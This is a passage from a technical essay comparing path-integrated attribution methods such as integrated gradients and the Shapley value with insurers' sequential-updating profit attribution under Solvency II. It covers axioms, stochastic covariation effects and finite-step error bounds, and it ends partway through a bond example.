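# Is path-integrated attribution forced for neural networks? Aumann-Shapley axioms, insurers' profit attribution and the limits of sequential ablation

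## What do an insurer's profit statement and a network's explanation have in common?

Attribution means splitting a change in a function's value among the inputs that changed. An insurer does this when its balance sheet has moved over a year and it has to state how much of the movement came from each of interest rates, exchange rates and deaths among its policyholders. Researchers do it when a neural network labels a photograph and they want to know which pixels raised the score for that label. For this purpose, a neural network is just a function that turns a list of numbers, such as pixel intensities, into an output, such as a score, through a long chain of simple arithmetic operations with weights fixed by training.

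Both groups have the same mathematical problem. Given a function $f$ of $n$ variables, a start $x'$ and an end $x$, an attribution is a list of numbers $A_1, \dots, A_n$, where $A_i$ is how much variable $i$ contributed to the change $f(x) - f(x')$. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, put the problem in this general form and took their tools from cost sharing, the branch of economics about dividing a joint bill among several users. Their main example is a firm that buys a good abroad. Its expenditure is the amount bought times the foreign price times the exchange rate. If one department controls the amount and another negotiates the price, the firm may use the attribution to decide who gets a bonus. Mukund Sundararajan later applied the idea to networks with Taly and Yan. Their paper *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) defines an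 attribution in the same way and calls the start $x'$ the baseline. For an image network, the baseline might be an all-black picture. For an insurer, it is last year's values of the risk factors, the quantities that drive the balance sheet.

If $f$ is a weighted sum of its inputs, each input clearly contributes its weight times its own change. Most balance sheets and all useful networks are more complicated. For example, the price of a foreign stock in home currency is its local price times the exchange rate. When both rise, part of the gain exists only because they rose together, and it isn't obvious how much of that part to attribute to each.

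### Why insurers must do it and network researchers want to

Article 123 of Solvency II, the European Union directive that sets capital rules for insurers, requires them to review the causes and sources of profits and losses at least once a year for each major business unit. They must also show how the risk categories in their internal model, the insurer's own model for calculating how much capital it needs, explain those profits and losses. The article appears in *Profit and loss attribution*, a rulebook page of EIOPA, the EU's insurance authority. A practitioners' book chapter, *Profit and Loss Attribution*, explains that a firm can learn a good deal about its risks by breaking down a year's result, because the result contains the effects of every risk that materialised during the year.

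Article 240 of a 2015 regulation, on the second of EIOPA's *Profit and loss attribution* pages, requires the attribution to be objective, transparent and consistent over time, but does not specify a formula. Insurers typically divide investment results among interest rates, credit spreads, equities, real estate and foreign exchange, according to Flaig and Junike's *Profit and loss attribution* (2023).

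Britain no longer makes the profit attribution mandatory, according to Actuarial Post's *What does Solvency UK mean for GI Internal Models*, but it still requires a related exercise. Under the Bank of England's *AoC.01* (2024), firms with an internal model must explain the yearly change in their capital requirement. They list each material cause and its amount, in the order used in their internal analysis, and the template computes a "balancing item" for any change those causes don't explain.

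The international accounting standard *IFRS 17 Insurance Contracts* (IFRS Foundation, 2017) also requires insurers to provide tables that show how the opening balance becomes the closing balance, with separate amounts for changes that relate to past, current and future service, for cash flows and for insurance finance income or expenses. These accounting categories are not risk factors in the strict sense, but Christiansen (2021), in *On the decomposition of an insurer's profits and losses*, counts the standard among the rules that require insurers to identify and quantify the sources of their profits.

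Network researchers have practical motives. Sundararajan and colleagues wanted to debug models, extract rules from them and show a doctor which part of a retinal image led a network to its grade for diabetic eye disease. One network they studied predicts whether a molecule is active against a target such as a protein. Several atoms in the same molecule received identical attributions although they had different neighbours, which made no chemical sense. The cause was a design flaw that kept the network from fully combining information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

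The method from that paper, integrated gradients (IG), adds up a function's rates of change along a straight line from baseline to input. It is now a standard tool for scoring the words and word fragments that a language model reads, according to *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026). Researchers also apply it to components inside the model. The survey *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) describes a procedure that uses IG to score each neuron's part in processing the supplied text, then reweights the highest-scoring neurons so that the model keeps closer to that text. A misleading attribution here would lead someone to alter the wrong part of the model. The original paper applied IG only to inputs, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that this gap led to many techniques for internal components that need not satisfy the axioms behind IG.

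### One function, several answers

A small example shows how far the recipes can disagree. Let $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 x_2$, with start $(0,0)$ and end $(1,1)$. The function is 0 at the start, at $(1,0)$ and at $(0,1)$, and 1 at the end, which leaves a change of 1 to divide between the two inputs.

The simplest idea is the one-at-a-time change: move a single factor, record the effect and reset the factor before moving the next. From the start this gives

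- for $x_1$: $f(1,0) - f(0,0) = 0$
- for $x_2$: $f(0,1) - f(0,0) = 0$

and the whole change remains unexplained. One can also begin at the end and put one input at a time back to its baseline value:

- for $x_1$: $f(1,1) - f(0,1) = 1$
- for $x_2$: $f(1,1) - f(1,0) = 1$

Now the effects sum to 2, twice the change that occurred. Network researchers use this backward version when they ablate, which means replacing an input or an internal activation with a reference value and recording how the output changes. Each of the four numbers is the correct effect of one particular change, but the effects are not shares of a total.

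Sequential updating (SU) moves the factors from old to new value one after another, without resetting the earlier ones, and credits each with the change it causes at its turn. Each step begins where the previous one ended, so the credits always sum to the full change. *Sequential decompositions at their limit* (Junike, Stier and Christiansen, 2022) traces the technique to the economists Oaxaca and Blinder, who used it in 1973 to break down wage gaps between groups. The credits depend on the order, however. If $x_1$ moves first, it gets $f(1,0) - f(0,0) = 0$ and $x_2$ gets $f(1,1) - f(1,0) = 1$. If $x_2$ moves first, it gets $f(0,1) - f(0,0) = 0$ and $x_1$ gets $f(1,1) - f(0,1) = 1$. The result is $(0,1)$ in the first order and $(1,0)$ in the second. With $n$ factors there are $n!$ possible orders, which is 6 for three factors and more than three million for ten.

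Flaig and Junike show with market data from 2003 that the order can mislead an investor. A European investor holds the S&P 500 share index and sells enough dollars forward to hedge the holding at its initial value. Over the year, the index rose from 880 to 1,110, the dollar fell from 0.95 to 0.79 euros, and the position gained 181.7 euros. If the exchange rate comes first, its contribution is 0, because the hedge is perfect while the index is unchanged. If the index comes first, the exchange rate contributes a loss of 36.8 euros, because the hedge does not cover the gains on the index. An investor who sees only the first result could conclude that no currency risk is left.

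An obvious remedy is to average over all orders. The result is the baseline Shapley value, named after Lloyd Shapley, who devised it in game theory to divide a group's gains among its members. For $x_1^2 x_2$ each input gets $\tfrac{1}{2}(0 + 1) = \tfrac{1}{2}$. In the hedging example the exchange rate gets half of −36.8, a loss of 18.4 euros. Flaig and Junike print a gain of 20.45 euros, which does not follow from their formula and inputs. Averaging over all orders takes a lot of computation. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000! orders, and even one order takes 10,000 runs of the network.

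### What the gradient adds

All the methods so far evaluate the function only at points where each input has either its old value or its new one. Derivatives describe how the function changes between those points. The partial derivative of $f$ with respect to $x_i$, written $\partial f / \partial x_i$, is the rate at which $f$ changes when $x_i$ changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. The gradient is the list of all partial derivatives, which for the running example are $2x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2$.

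Multiplying each entry of the gradient at the end point by the change in that input can give attributions that do not sum to the change in output. At $(1,1)$ the products are 2 and 1, which total 3, while the output changes by only 1. Sun and Sundararajan give a less artificial example, again with the firm that buys abroad. Suppose the amount rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5. The products are then 18, 82.5 and 30, which total 130.5, while expenditure rises by only 86.

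The shortcut can also give too little credit. Sundararajan and colleagues use a network with a single input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU is a common building block of networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. This function equals $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stays at 1 after that. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and the only input must be responsible. But the function is flat at $x = 2$, which researchers call saturation, so its gradient there is 0 and the shortcut gives the input no credit.

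Both failures come from reading the slope at one point and using it for the whole journey. The cure is to read it everywhere along the way. Choose a curve $\gamma$ that leads from $x'$ to $x$, with $\gamma(0) = x'$ and $\gamma(1) = x$, and cut it into small steps. At each step multiply the partial derivative for input $i$ by the distance that input $i$ moves, and add up the products. As the steps shrink, the sum approaches a line integral:

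$$A_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\gamma(t))\, \gamma_i'(t)\, dt$$

An attribution of this form is a path method. Its credits sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, because at every moment the partial derivatives times the speeds of the inputs add up to the speed of $f$ itself. IG is the path method along the straight line $\gamma(t) = x' + t(x - x')$. Each input then moves at the constant speed $x_i - x_i'$, which can go in front of the integral:

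$$A_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\bigl(x' + t(x - x')\bigr)\, dt$$

Since the 1970s, economists have known this formula as the Aumann-Shapley method of cost sharing. In the running example, the line is $(t, t)$, so $x_1$ gets $\int_0^1 2t^2\, dt = \tfrac{2}{3}$ and $x_2$ gets $\int_0^1 t^2\, dt = \tfrac{1}{3}$. In the saturation example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second, so IG returns $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, the full rise. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to come within 5%.

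The straight line is only one possible path, however. Sequential updating is also a path method, and its path follows the edges of the square, going all the way in one direction and then in the other. If instead $x_1 = t$ and $x_2 = t^k$ for some positive $k$, the credits are $\tfrac{2}{2+k}$ and $\tfrac{k}{2+k}$. This is IG when $k = 1$ and happens to agree with the Shapley value when $k = 2$. Varying $k$ can produce any split of the total into two positive parts.

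### Choosing by axioms

Such disagreement is common outside toy examples. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that both explanations ranked the inputs identically. Experiments are a poor way to settle these disagreements because nobody knows the true attribution in advance. Researchers in both fields therefore use axioms, which are properties that any acceptable attribution should have, and look for methods that satisfy them all.

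Additivity, which machine-learning papers call completeness, requires the attributions to sum to the whole change in the function's value. Dummy requires an input that never affects the function's value to receive zero. Linearity requires the attribution of a weighted sum of two functions to be the same weighted sum of their attributions. Symmetry requires two inputs to receive equal credit if swapping them never changes the function's value and they have the same starting value and the same final value.

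Every method above satisfies dummy and linearity, so we need the other two axioms to tell them apart. Symmetry doesn't constrain the credits for $x_1^2 x_2$, because the inputs play different roles. The last column of the table therefore gives each method's credits for $x_1 x_2$, again from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, where symmetry requires them to be equal.

| Method | Credits for $x_1^2 x_2$ | Sum (should be 1) | Credits for $x_1 x_2$ |
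| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One at a time, from the start | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| One at a time, from the end | 1, 1 | 2 | 1, 1 |
| Gradient at the end times change | 2, 1 | 3 | 1, 1 |
| SU, $x_1$ first | 0, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 |
| SU, $x_2$ first | 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| Path $x_1 = t$, $x_2 = t^2$ | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| Baseline Shapley value | 1/2, 1/2 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| IG | 2/3, 1/3 | 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |

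Only the Shapley value and IG pass, and they differ by a sixth on $x_1^2 x_2$. Any weighted average of the two also passes, so these four axioms leave infinitely many answers. There are stronger claims in both fields. Christiansen proved that, under certain conditions, a different set of axioms leads insurers to sequential updating in infinitely small steps, and Sundararajan and colleagues argue that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Is there a set of axioms, reasonable for both insurers and networks, that leaves only one of these answers?

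## Why do the insurers' axioms lead to infinitesimal updating, and when do they not?

Christiansen's axioms leave a single answer in many cases, but they use information that the earlier examples lacked. His insurer knows how each risk factor moved during the year as well as where it started and ended. Here $X_i(t)$ is the value of factor $i$ at time $t$, and $f(X(t))$ is the resulting value of the insurer's own funds (assets minus liabilities), discounted to the start of the period. An attribution is a set of running totals $A_1(t), \dots, A_n(t)$ that begin at 0, where $A_i(t)$ is what factor $i$ has contributed by time $t$. Christiansen also lets the value depend on the whole history of the factors up to $t$, but current values are enough to follow the argument.

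### Three axioms for a recorded history

Additivity requires the running totals to sum to $f(X(t)) - f(X(0))$ at every time $t$, not just on 31 December. If the insurer closes its books on 10 May, the credits accumulated by then must add up to the change so far.

Normalization requires $A_i$ to stay constant during any interval in which factor $i$ does not change, even if other factors do. This is much stronger than the dummy axiom, which only concerns inputs that never affect $f$. Normalization also applies to a factor that strongly affects $f$ but does not change for a week.

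These two axioms already rule out many attribution methods. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2 x_2$ again, and suppose that $x_1$ rises from 0 to 1 between January and June and $x_2$ does the same between July and December. Until the end of June $x_2$ receives no credit, so $x_1$ must receive the whole change in $f$, which is 0 because $x_2$ is still 0. From July $x_1$ receives no credit, so $x_2$ must receive the whole change of 1. The only credits that satisfy both axioms are therefore 0 for $x_1$ and 1 for $x_2$. The baseline Shapley value gives ½ to each, so it fails for this history. Sequential updating in a single annual step with $x_2$ first also fails, because it gives $x_1$ a running credit of $x_1(t)^2 x_2(t)$, which rises from 0 to 1 in the second half of the year while $x_1$ is constant.

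That last case contradicts a proposition in Christiansen's paper that sequential updating is normalized on any grid of dates. His proof works for the factor updated first in each step, but any other factor can still receive credit after it stops moving if it stops between two grid dates. This excess credit comes from a single step and disappears as the steps shrink, at least when $f$ is continuous, so the error does not affect his main theorems in the cases considered here.

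Stability concerns flaws in the data, since figures reach the insurer late and some arrive only once a month or once a year. Christiansen models each factor's delay with a nondecreasing function $\tau_i(t) \le t$, so that at time $t$ the insurer sees $X_i(\tau_i(t))$ instead of $X_i(t)$. For example, if $t is measured in years, $\tau_i(t) = \lfloor t \rfloor$ rounds $t$ down to a whole number, so the insurer sees only year-end values. Delays can differ between factors, so events may appear in the wrong order.

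An attribution rule must assign credits for each of these imperfect records, and those credits must also satisfy additivity and normalization. Stability then requires that the credits calculated from the records converge to the credits for the true history as the delays shrink to zero and the gaps fill in. Since the factors are random, Christiansen uses convergence in probability, which means that the chance of the two sets of credits differing by more than any fixed amount goes to zero. The insurer chooses which kinds of delay to admit, and stability is harder to satisfy the more kinds it admits.

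The three axioms hold the function fixed and vary only the record of how the factors changed. They do not include linearity or symmetry.

### Why at most one attribution satisfies them

The proof is short. It has three steps.

1. Construct a record in which the factors take turns. Imagine a data office that publishes last week's figures. From Monday to Wednesday it plays back last week's exchange rate at faster than normal speed and holds the interest rate fixed. From Thursday to Sunday it holds the exchange rate fixed and plays back the interest rate. Every value appears eventually, but only one factor moves at a time. Christiansen calls delays of this kind phased.
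2. Work out the credits for that record. While only the exchange rate moves, normalization gives the interest rate nothing, so by additivity the exchange rate receives the entire change in $f$. The same reasoning applies when the interest rate moves. This fixes every credit, so any two rules that satisfy both axioms agree on this record.
3. Shorten the turns from weeks to days, then to hours, and so on. If a rule is stable, its credits for these records converge to its credits for the true history. Two stable rules that agree at every stage must also agree in the limit.

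By Christiansen's Theorem 5.1, there is at most one additive, normalized and stable attribution if the admitted delays include a sequence of phased delays that shrinks to zero. The theorem does not establish that such an attribution exists.

Infinitesimal sequential updating (ISU) cuts the year into steps, updates every factor once in each step, and takes the limit as the steps shrink. By Theorem 5.2, if this limit exists for all the records in question and is stable, it satisfies all three axioms. By Theorem 5.1, no other attribution does. An insurer therefore has to choose which delays to admit, calculate the ISU limit and check that it is stable before treating it as the only acceptable attribution. Christiansen warns that the limit may not exist.

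The proof depends mostly on stability. Its first two steps replace the factors' actual movements with a sequence in which they change one at a time, and stability is the assumption that this replacement does not distort the attribution. That assumption may fail if two factors always move together in a way that matters for the balance sheet.

### What the limit is on a smooth curve

Suppose that the factors move along a smooth curve without any randomness and that $f$ has continuous partial derivatives. In the step from $t_l$ to $t_{l+1}$, sequential updating moves factor $i$ while the others stay at either their old or their new values, depending on the order. By the mean value theorem, the resulting change in $f$ equals

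$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\xi_l)\,\bigl(X_i(t_{l+1}) - X_i(t_l)\bigr)$$

where $\xi_l$ is some point between the corners of that step. The order of the factors affects only the location of $\xi_l$. As the steps shrink, the corners close in on the curve and the choice between them stops mattering. The sum over all steps converges to

$$A_i(t) = \int_0^t \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(X(s))\, X_i'(s)\, ds$$

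which is the line integral of a path method, with the observed history as its path.

Stability also holds here. A small delay only slightly shifts the points at which we evaluate the partial derivatives, and because the delayed record never steps back in time, no factor travels further in it than in reality. Both of Christiansen's conditions hold, so his axioms force the line integral.

If $x_1$ and $x_2$ both rise evenly from 0 to 1, the curve is the straight line and the credits for $x_1^2 x_2$ are ⅔ and ⅓, the same as for integrated gradients. With twelve monthly steps, $x_1$ gets 0.62 if it moves first and 0.71 if it moves second, and both values approach ⅔ as the steps get shorter. But if $x_1 = t$ and $x_2 = t^2$, the credits are ½ and ½. The axioms determine the credits for the curve the insurer has recorded, so they lead to integrated gradients only if the factors happened to move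 in proportion.

### Investment gains and deaths

The earlier paper *A General Surplus Decomposition Principle in Life Insurance* (Jetses and Christiansen, 2021) developed ISU for with-profit policies. In these policies, the insurer makes cautious assumptions about interest and deaths, and a surplus builds up when things turn out better than assumed. Regulation requires the insurer to return most of this surplus to policyholders. In Germany, the insurer must also distinguish surplus due to demographic trends, investment success and changes in administration costs. The split determines who gets the money, because the insurer usually keeps the gains and losses from chance fluctuations in individual deaths, which average out in a large portfolio, while the surplus from cautious trend assumptions mainly belongs to the policyholders.

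A small example shows how the order affects the result. Suppose an insurer holds a reserve of 100 euros for each policy, and the policy pays out only if the policyholder survives to the end of the contract. The insurer assumed 2% interest and 1% deaths for the year, so it needs $102 / 0.99 = 103.03$ euros at the end of the year for every survivor. It actually earned 5%, and 3% of the policyholders died. It now has 105 euros per original policy and needs only $0.97 \times 103.03 = 99.94$, leaving a surplus of 5.06 euros.

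The standard German formula credits investments with the reserve times the extra interest, $100 \times 0.03 = 3.00$ euros, and mortality with the year-end reserve times the extra deaths, $103.03 \times 0.02 = 2.06$ euros. The full formula has a third part for policyholders who cancel. Jetses and Christiansen show that this formula is sequential updating in one annual step, with investments first. If mortality goes first, investments get 2.94 euros and mortality 2.12. If interest and deaths accrue evenly over the year, ISU gives 2.97 and 2.09 in either order. The two sequential orders differ by only six cents per 100 euros, but nothing justifies one over the other, and Jetses and Christiansen recommend that insurers replace the traditional formula with ISU.

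They prove that the order makes no difference in their life-insurance model as long as investment returns and the processes that describe deaths and cancellations never jump at the same moment. In that case, even the effects of changing one factor at a time sum to the whole surplus in the limit of ever smaller steps, if the insurer resets each factor at the end of every step.

Christiansen applies his axioms to a portfolio of policies that, like those in the example, pay only on survival. At each moment, the profit from investments is the reserve times the difference between the actual and the assumed return. The profit from mortality is the reserves that deaths release minus the amount the insurer expected them to release. Actuaries already used this split and justified it with informal arguments. Christiansen proves that it is stable under every possible delay, so it is the only split that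 satisfies his three axioms. He assumes here that the investment portfolio has a rate of return at each moment, so its value moves without jumps or the jitter of a share price.

### When factors move together

Share prices and exchange rates do jitter. Financial models usually represent them with Brownian motion, a continuous random path that is rough at every scale. This changes what happens in the limit, and a product of two factors is enough to see why. Let $X_1$ be an exchange rate and $X_2$ the price of a foreign stock, so that $X_1 X_2$ is the stock's value in home currency. Over one step the value changes by

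$$X_2\,\Delta X_1 + X_1\,\Delta X_2 + \Delta X_1\,\Delta X_2$$

where $X_1$ and $X_2$ are the values at the start of the step. The last term exists only because both factors moved, and sequential updating gives it to whichever factor moves second.

On a smooth path with $n$ steps, each factor moves by roughly $1/n$ per step. The joint terms are of size $1/n^2$, so $n$ of them sum to about $1/n$, which vanishes as $n$ grows. On a Brownian path, each factor moves by roughly $1/\sqrt{n}$ per step, so the joint terms are of size $1/n$ and their sum need not vanish. Positive and negative joint terms cancel in the limit if the two factors are independent, but if the factors are correlated, the terms add up to their covariation, written $[X_1, X_2]$.

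In an extreme case, both factors start at 0 and follow the same $n$ coin tosses, each moving up by $1/\sqrt{n}$ on heads and down by $1/\sqrt{n}$ on tails. Every joint term is $1/n$, so they sum to 1 however large $n$ is. If both factors end at $B$, the product has risen by $B^2$. The factor that moves first in each step gets $(B^2 - 1)/2$ and the other gets $(B^2 + 1)/2$. Since $B^2$ is 1 on average, the first factor gets 0 on average and the second gets the entire gain, although the two factors are identical.

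Junike, Stier and Christiansen (2025), in *Profit and loss decomposition in continuous time and approximations*, give the general formula. If $f$ has continuous second derivatives and the factors have continuous paths, sequential updating converges to

$$A_i = \int \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\, dX_i + \frac{1}{2} \int \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2}\, d[X_i, X_i] + \sum_{j \text{ before } i} \int \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i \partial x_j}\, d[X_i, X_j]$$

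The first integral is the counterpart of the line integral. The second corrects for the roughness of factor $i$'s own path and must be assigned to factor $i$ under normalization. The sum contains the joint effects with every factor that moves before $i$ in each step, so it depends on the order. When the covariation between every pair of factors is zero, the sum is zero and all orders agree. On smooth paths the second integral is zero too, which leaves the line integral. If $f$ is not smooth, for example if it has a kink like $|x_1 - x_2|$, the limit may not exist.

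*Sequential decompositions at their limit*, the earlier version of the same paper by Junike and colleagues, considers a European who invests in the S&P 500 from October 2021 to October 2022. The index fell by 17% and the dollar rose by 18% against the euro, so an investment of 100 euros lost only about 2. Using the start and end values alone, the exchange rate contributes a gain of 18.0 euros if it moves first and 14.9 if it moves second. The difference of 3.1 euros is the joint effect, and it is larger than the total loss. Finer steps take account of what happened along the way, but no number of steps can remove the covariation. With the figures from a simulation by Junike and colleagues, an annual volatility of 40% for the stock and 5% for the exchange rate and a correlation of −0.4, the covariation would come to about 0.8% of the position's value per year.

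Stability fails in this case, so Christiansen's theorem does not cover it. Junike and colleagues prove this with an example in which two factors follow the same Brownian motion $B$ and the balance sheet is their product. They construct phased delays in which the first factor's data always lag behind the second's. As these delays shrink, the first factor's credit converges to $(B_t^2 + t)/2$. If the second factor lags instead, the first factor's credit converges to $(B_t^2 - t)/2$. The two limits differ by $t$, even though the delayed data converge to the same true history in both cases.

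The paper presents this as a failure of ISU, but every rule that satisfies additivity and normalization has the same two limits, because those two axioms alone determine the credits on phased records. If the insurer admits both kinds of delay, no attribution satisfies all three axioms. Junike and colleagues conclude that stability is a rather strong assumption. I would go further and say that an insurer with correlated market risks cannot have it.

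### Simultaneous jumps and the average over orders

Jumps cause the same problem. An overnight announcement can move a share index and an exchange rate at once, so both changes fall in the same step, however short the steps are. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ jump together from 0 to 1, ISU's attribution for $x_1^2 x_2$ is 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$ when $x_1$ is updated first, and the reverse when $x_2$ is updated first. Stability fails here too, because a slight delay in one factor's data can determine which jump appears first.

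Averaging over all orders removes the dependence. Jetses and Christiansen had already proposed this for cases in which a joint effect remains, and Junike and colleagues call the result infinitesimal averaged sequential updating (IASU). For any two factors, each comes before the other in exactly half of the orders, so when the paths are continuous each of them receives half of their joint effect. For the foreign stock, the exchange rate's contribution is

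$$A_1 = \int X_2\, dX_1 + \frac{1}{2}[X_1, X_2]$$

and the stock price gets the same expression with the roles swapped. In the coin-toss example both factors get $B^2/2$. At a simultaneous jump, IASU averages the sequential updates from the values just before the jump to the values just after it, which is the baseline Shapley value for that jump.

The credits for $x_1^2 x_2$ therefore depend on how the factors got from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$:

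| What the insurer observed | ISU | IASU |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1$ rises, then $x_2$ | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| $x_2$ rises, then $x_1$ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Both rise evenly | 2/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 1/3 |
| $x_1 = t$, $x_2 = t^2$ | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Both jump at once | 0, 1 or 1, 0 | 1/2, 1/2 |

The same method gives integrated gradients when the factors rise evenly and the Shapley value when they jump together. An insurer therefore gets the Shapley value if it knows only the values at the start and end of the year and treats the change as one joint jump.

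Junike and colleagues also prove a uniqueness result for IASU that assumes symmetry instead of stability. They define a family of attributions called Itô decompositions, after Itô's formula for changes in functions of random processes. Every member gives factor $i$ the first two integrals in the formula above. The members differ in how they divide each pair's joint effect into fixed shares, and in how they weight the different orders when factors jump. IASU is the only member that is both additive and symmetric. Swapping the factors of a product does not change its value, so symmetry requires the two factors to get equal shares of their joint effect. Additivity requires those shares to sum to one.

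Uniqueness depends on the restriction to this family. All its members satisfy normalization by construction and are linear in $f$, so the theorem assumes a form of linearity that Christiansen's did not need. Without the restriction, a rule for two factors could, for example, use IASU whenever $f$ is symmetric in them and ISU in alphabetical order otherwise. This rule is additive and normalized, and it meets the symmetry axiom, which only constrains symmetric functions.

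### How many orders does an insurer have to calculate?

Averaging over every order of the risk factors soon becomes impossible as their number grows, but linearity helps if the balance sheet is a sum of simple parts. EIOPA's yearly comparison of insurers' risk models uses benchmark portfolios that contain about 71 instruments and depend on roughly 47 risk factors. Each instrument depends on at most three factors. A French government bond with five years to run, for instance, depends on the euro interest rate, the French credit spread and the passage of time. Junike and colleagues point out in the earlier version of their paper that an insurer can attribute each instrument separately and add up the results. This takes at most $71 \times 3! = 426$ sequential updates, each a complete run through the year, while averaging over all orders of the 47 factors takes $47! \approx 2.6 \times 10^{59}$.

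The final version has a shortcut that works even when one instrument depends on many factors. If no two factors jump at the same time, averaging two orders is enough in the limit, provided one is the reverse of the other. Any factor that comes before another in the first order comes after it in the second, so each pair's joint effect is split equally. Junike and colleagues tested this on an option with 30 risk factors (29 share prices and the passage of time), using monthly steps. The calculation with two orders took 390 seconds on a laptop, and they estimate that averaging all the orders would have taken more than 3,300 years.

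Until now, most practitioners have used one arbitrary order and a single annual step, according to the same paper. Using two opposite orders and monthly or weekly steps takes modest extra work and makes the attribution depend far less on arbitrary choices.

### When nobody observes the whole path

All these results take the path as given, but some risk factors have no daily record. Bond prices change every trading day, whereas a life table, which lists the probability of dying within a year at each age, usually appears once a year. Someone has to fill in the probabilities for the months between two tables.

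Atchadé, Christiansen and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters in *How the interpolation of life tables affects the decomposition of life insurance surplus*. Their example contract insures a 45-year-old from January 2005 and pays 100,000 euros if that person is alive 25 years later. Its value on any day is the product of a discount factor, taken from German government bond yields, and the probability of surviving to the end, taken from German life tables. They valued the contract on every business day from 2005 to 2020 and used daily averaged sequential updating to approximate IASU.

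They filled the gaps between life tables in three ways. Linear interpolation changes each death probability evenly from one table to the next. A method from the demographers Carter and Lee changes it at a constant percentage rate. The constant method keeps the old table until the end of the year, then switches to the new one. The linear and Carter-Lee methods gave almost identical attributions. All three gave similar results when the reporting date was the last day of the year, because they use the same death probabilities on that day.

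With reporting dates in the middle of the year, the constant method diverged from linear interpolation. In the tenth year of the contract, mortality contributed almost nothing under linear interpolation and almost 400 euros per insured person under the constant method. The gap comes from timing. A reporting year from July to June contains one year-end, so it includes one full change of life table under the constant method, but half of that change and half of the next under linear interpolation. The order of updating had little effect on the gap, since a single annual update gave nearly the same figures as daily averaging. The mid-year value of the contract also depends on the interpolation, so the two methods give different total changes as well as dividing them differently.

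The constant method is the same as the delay $\lfloor t \rfloor$ that Christiansen used to illustrate data that arrive once a year. Stability guarantees that the effect of such delays disappears as they shrink, but it doesn't limit the effect of a year-long delay. Atchadé and colleagues still recommend IASU, and they ask regulators to specify both the attribution method and how insurers should interpolate life tables.

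## How much error do finite steps leave?

An insurer updates its risk factors monthly or daily, and a neural network researcher adds up perhaps fifty gradients, so both only approximate the limit. On a smooth path, their errors shrink as the steps get smaller. With finite steps, the profit the insurer attributes to each factor still depends on the order in which it updates them, and the researcher's attributions usually don't add up exactly to the change in the network's output.

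### The gap between two orders

Suppose that two inputs move from 0 to 1. If $x_1$ moves last, it gets $f(1,1) - f(0,1)$. If it moves first, it gets $f(1,0) - f(0,0)$. The difference between these two credits is

$$G = f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0) = \int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1 \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_1 \partial x_2}\, dx_1\, dx_2$$

The mixed second derivative under the integral is the rate at which the slope in $x_1$ changes as $x_2$ moves. Integrating over $x_2$ gives the change in that slope, and integrating over $x_1$ turns slopes back into values of $f$. With two inputs, $G$ is also what remains of the total change in $f$ after subtracting the effect of changing each input alone from the starting point.

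The gap is zero if $f$ has the form $g(x_1) + h(x_2)$, and a single step then gives the same credits in either order. Mathematicians call a function of this form additive, but this property is unrelated to the additivity axiom.

Now let the inputs change by $D_1$ and $D_2$ along a straight line, and cut the line into $n$ equal steps. Each step has its own small rectangle, with sides $|D_1|/n$ and $|D_2|/n$. If the mixed derivative never exceeds $M$ in absolute value, the gap from one step is at most $M|D_1 D_2|/n^2$. Over all $n$ steps it is at most

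$$\frac{M\,|D_1 D_2|}{n}$$

so doubling the number of steps halves the bound.

With $d$ inputs, two orders can give input $i$ different credits only if some other input $j$ comes before $i$ in one order and after it in the other. Each such $j$ shifts the credit by at most $M_{ij}|D_i D_j|/n$, where $M_{ij}$ is the bound on the mixed derivative for that pair. The difference between any two orders is therefore at most

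$$\frac{|D_i|}{n} \sum_{j \neq i} M_{ij}\,|D_j|$$

The credit from any single order differs from the limit by at most half this amount, because during each update the other inputs are on average half a step away from their positions on the line. The sum has $d - 1$ terms, so a function with many interacting inputs may need many more steps than a function of two inputs.

For $x_1^2 x_2$ the mixed derivative is $2x_1$, which is at most 2, so the bound is $2/n$. The actual gap is $1/n$, because $2x_1$ averages 1 along the line. The table shows $x_1$'s credit.

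| Steps | $x_1$ first | $x_1$ last | Gap | Average of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.875 | 0.5 | 0.625 |
| 10 | 0.615 | 0.715 | 0.1 | 0.665 |
| 100 | 0.66165 | 0.67165 | 0.01 | 0.66665 |
| Limit | 2/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

A single order has an error of about $1/(2n)$. Averaging the two orders reduces this to $1/(6n^2)$, because their errors have opposite signs and nearly cancel. Getting within 0.01 of the limit takes about 50 steps in a single order, or five steps in each order when the two are averaged.

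### Why daily steps do not close the gap for insurers

The bound assumes a smooth path, so it does not cover correlated market prices, whose covariation remains at any step size. Flaig and Junike measured the result for a ten-year US corporate bond with an A rating, held by a European investor, in each year from 2003 to 2022. They priced it as

$$P = \frac{x}{(1 + r + s)^{10}}$$

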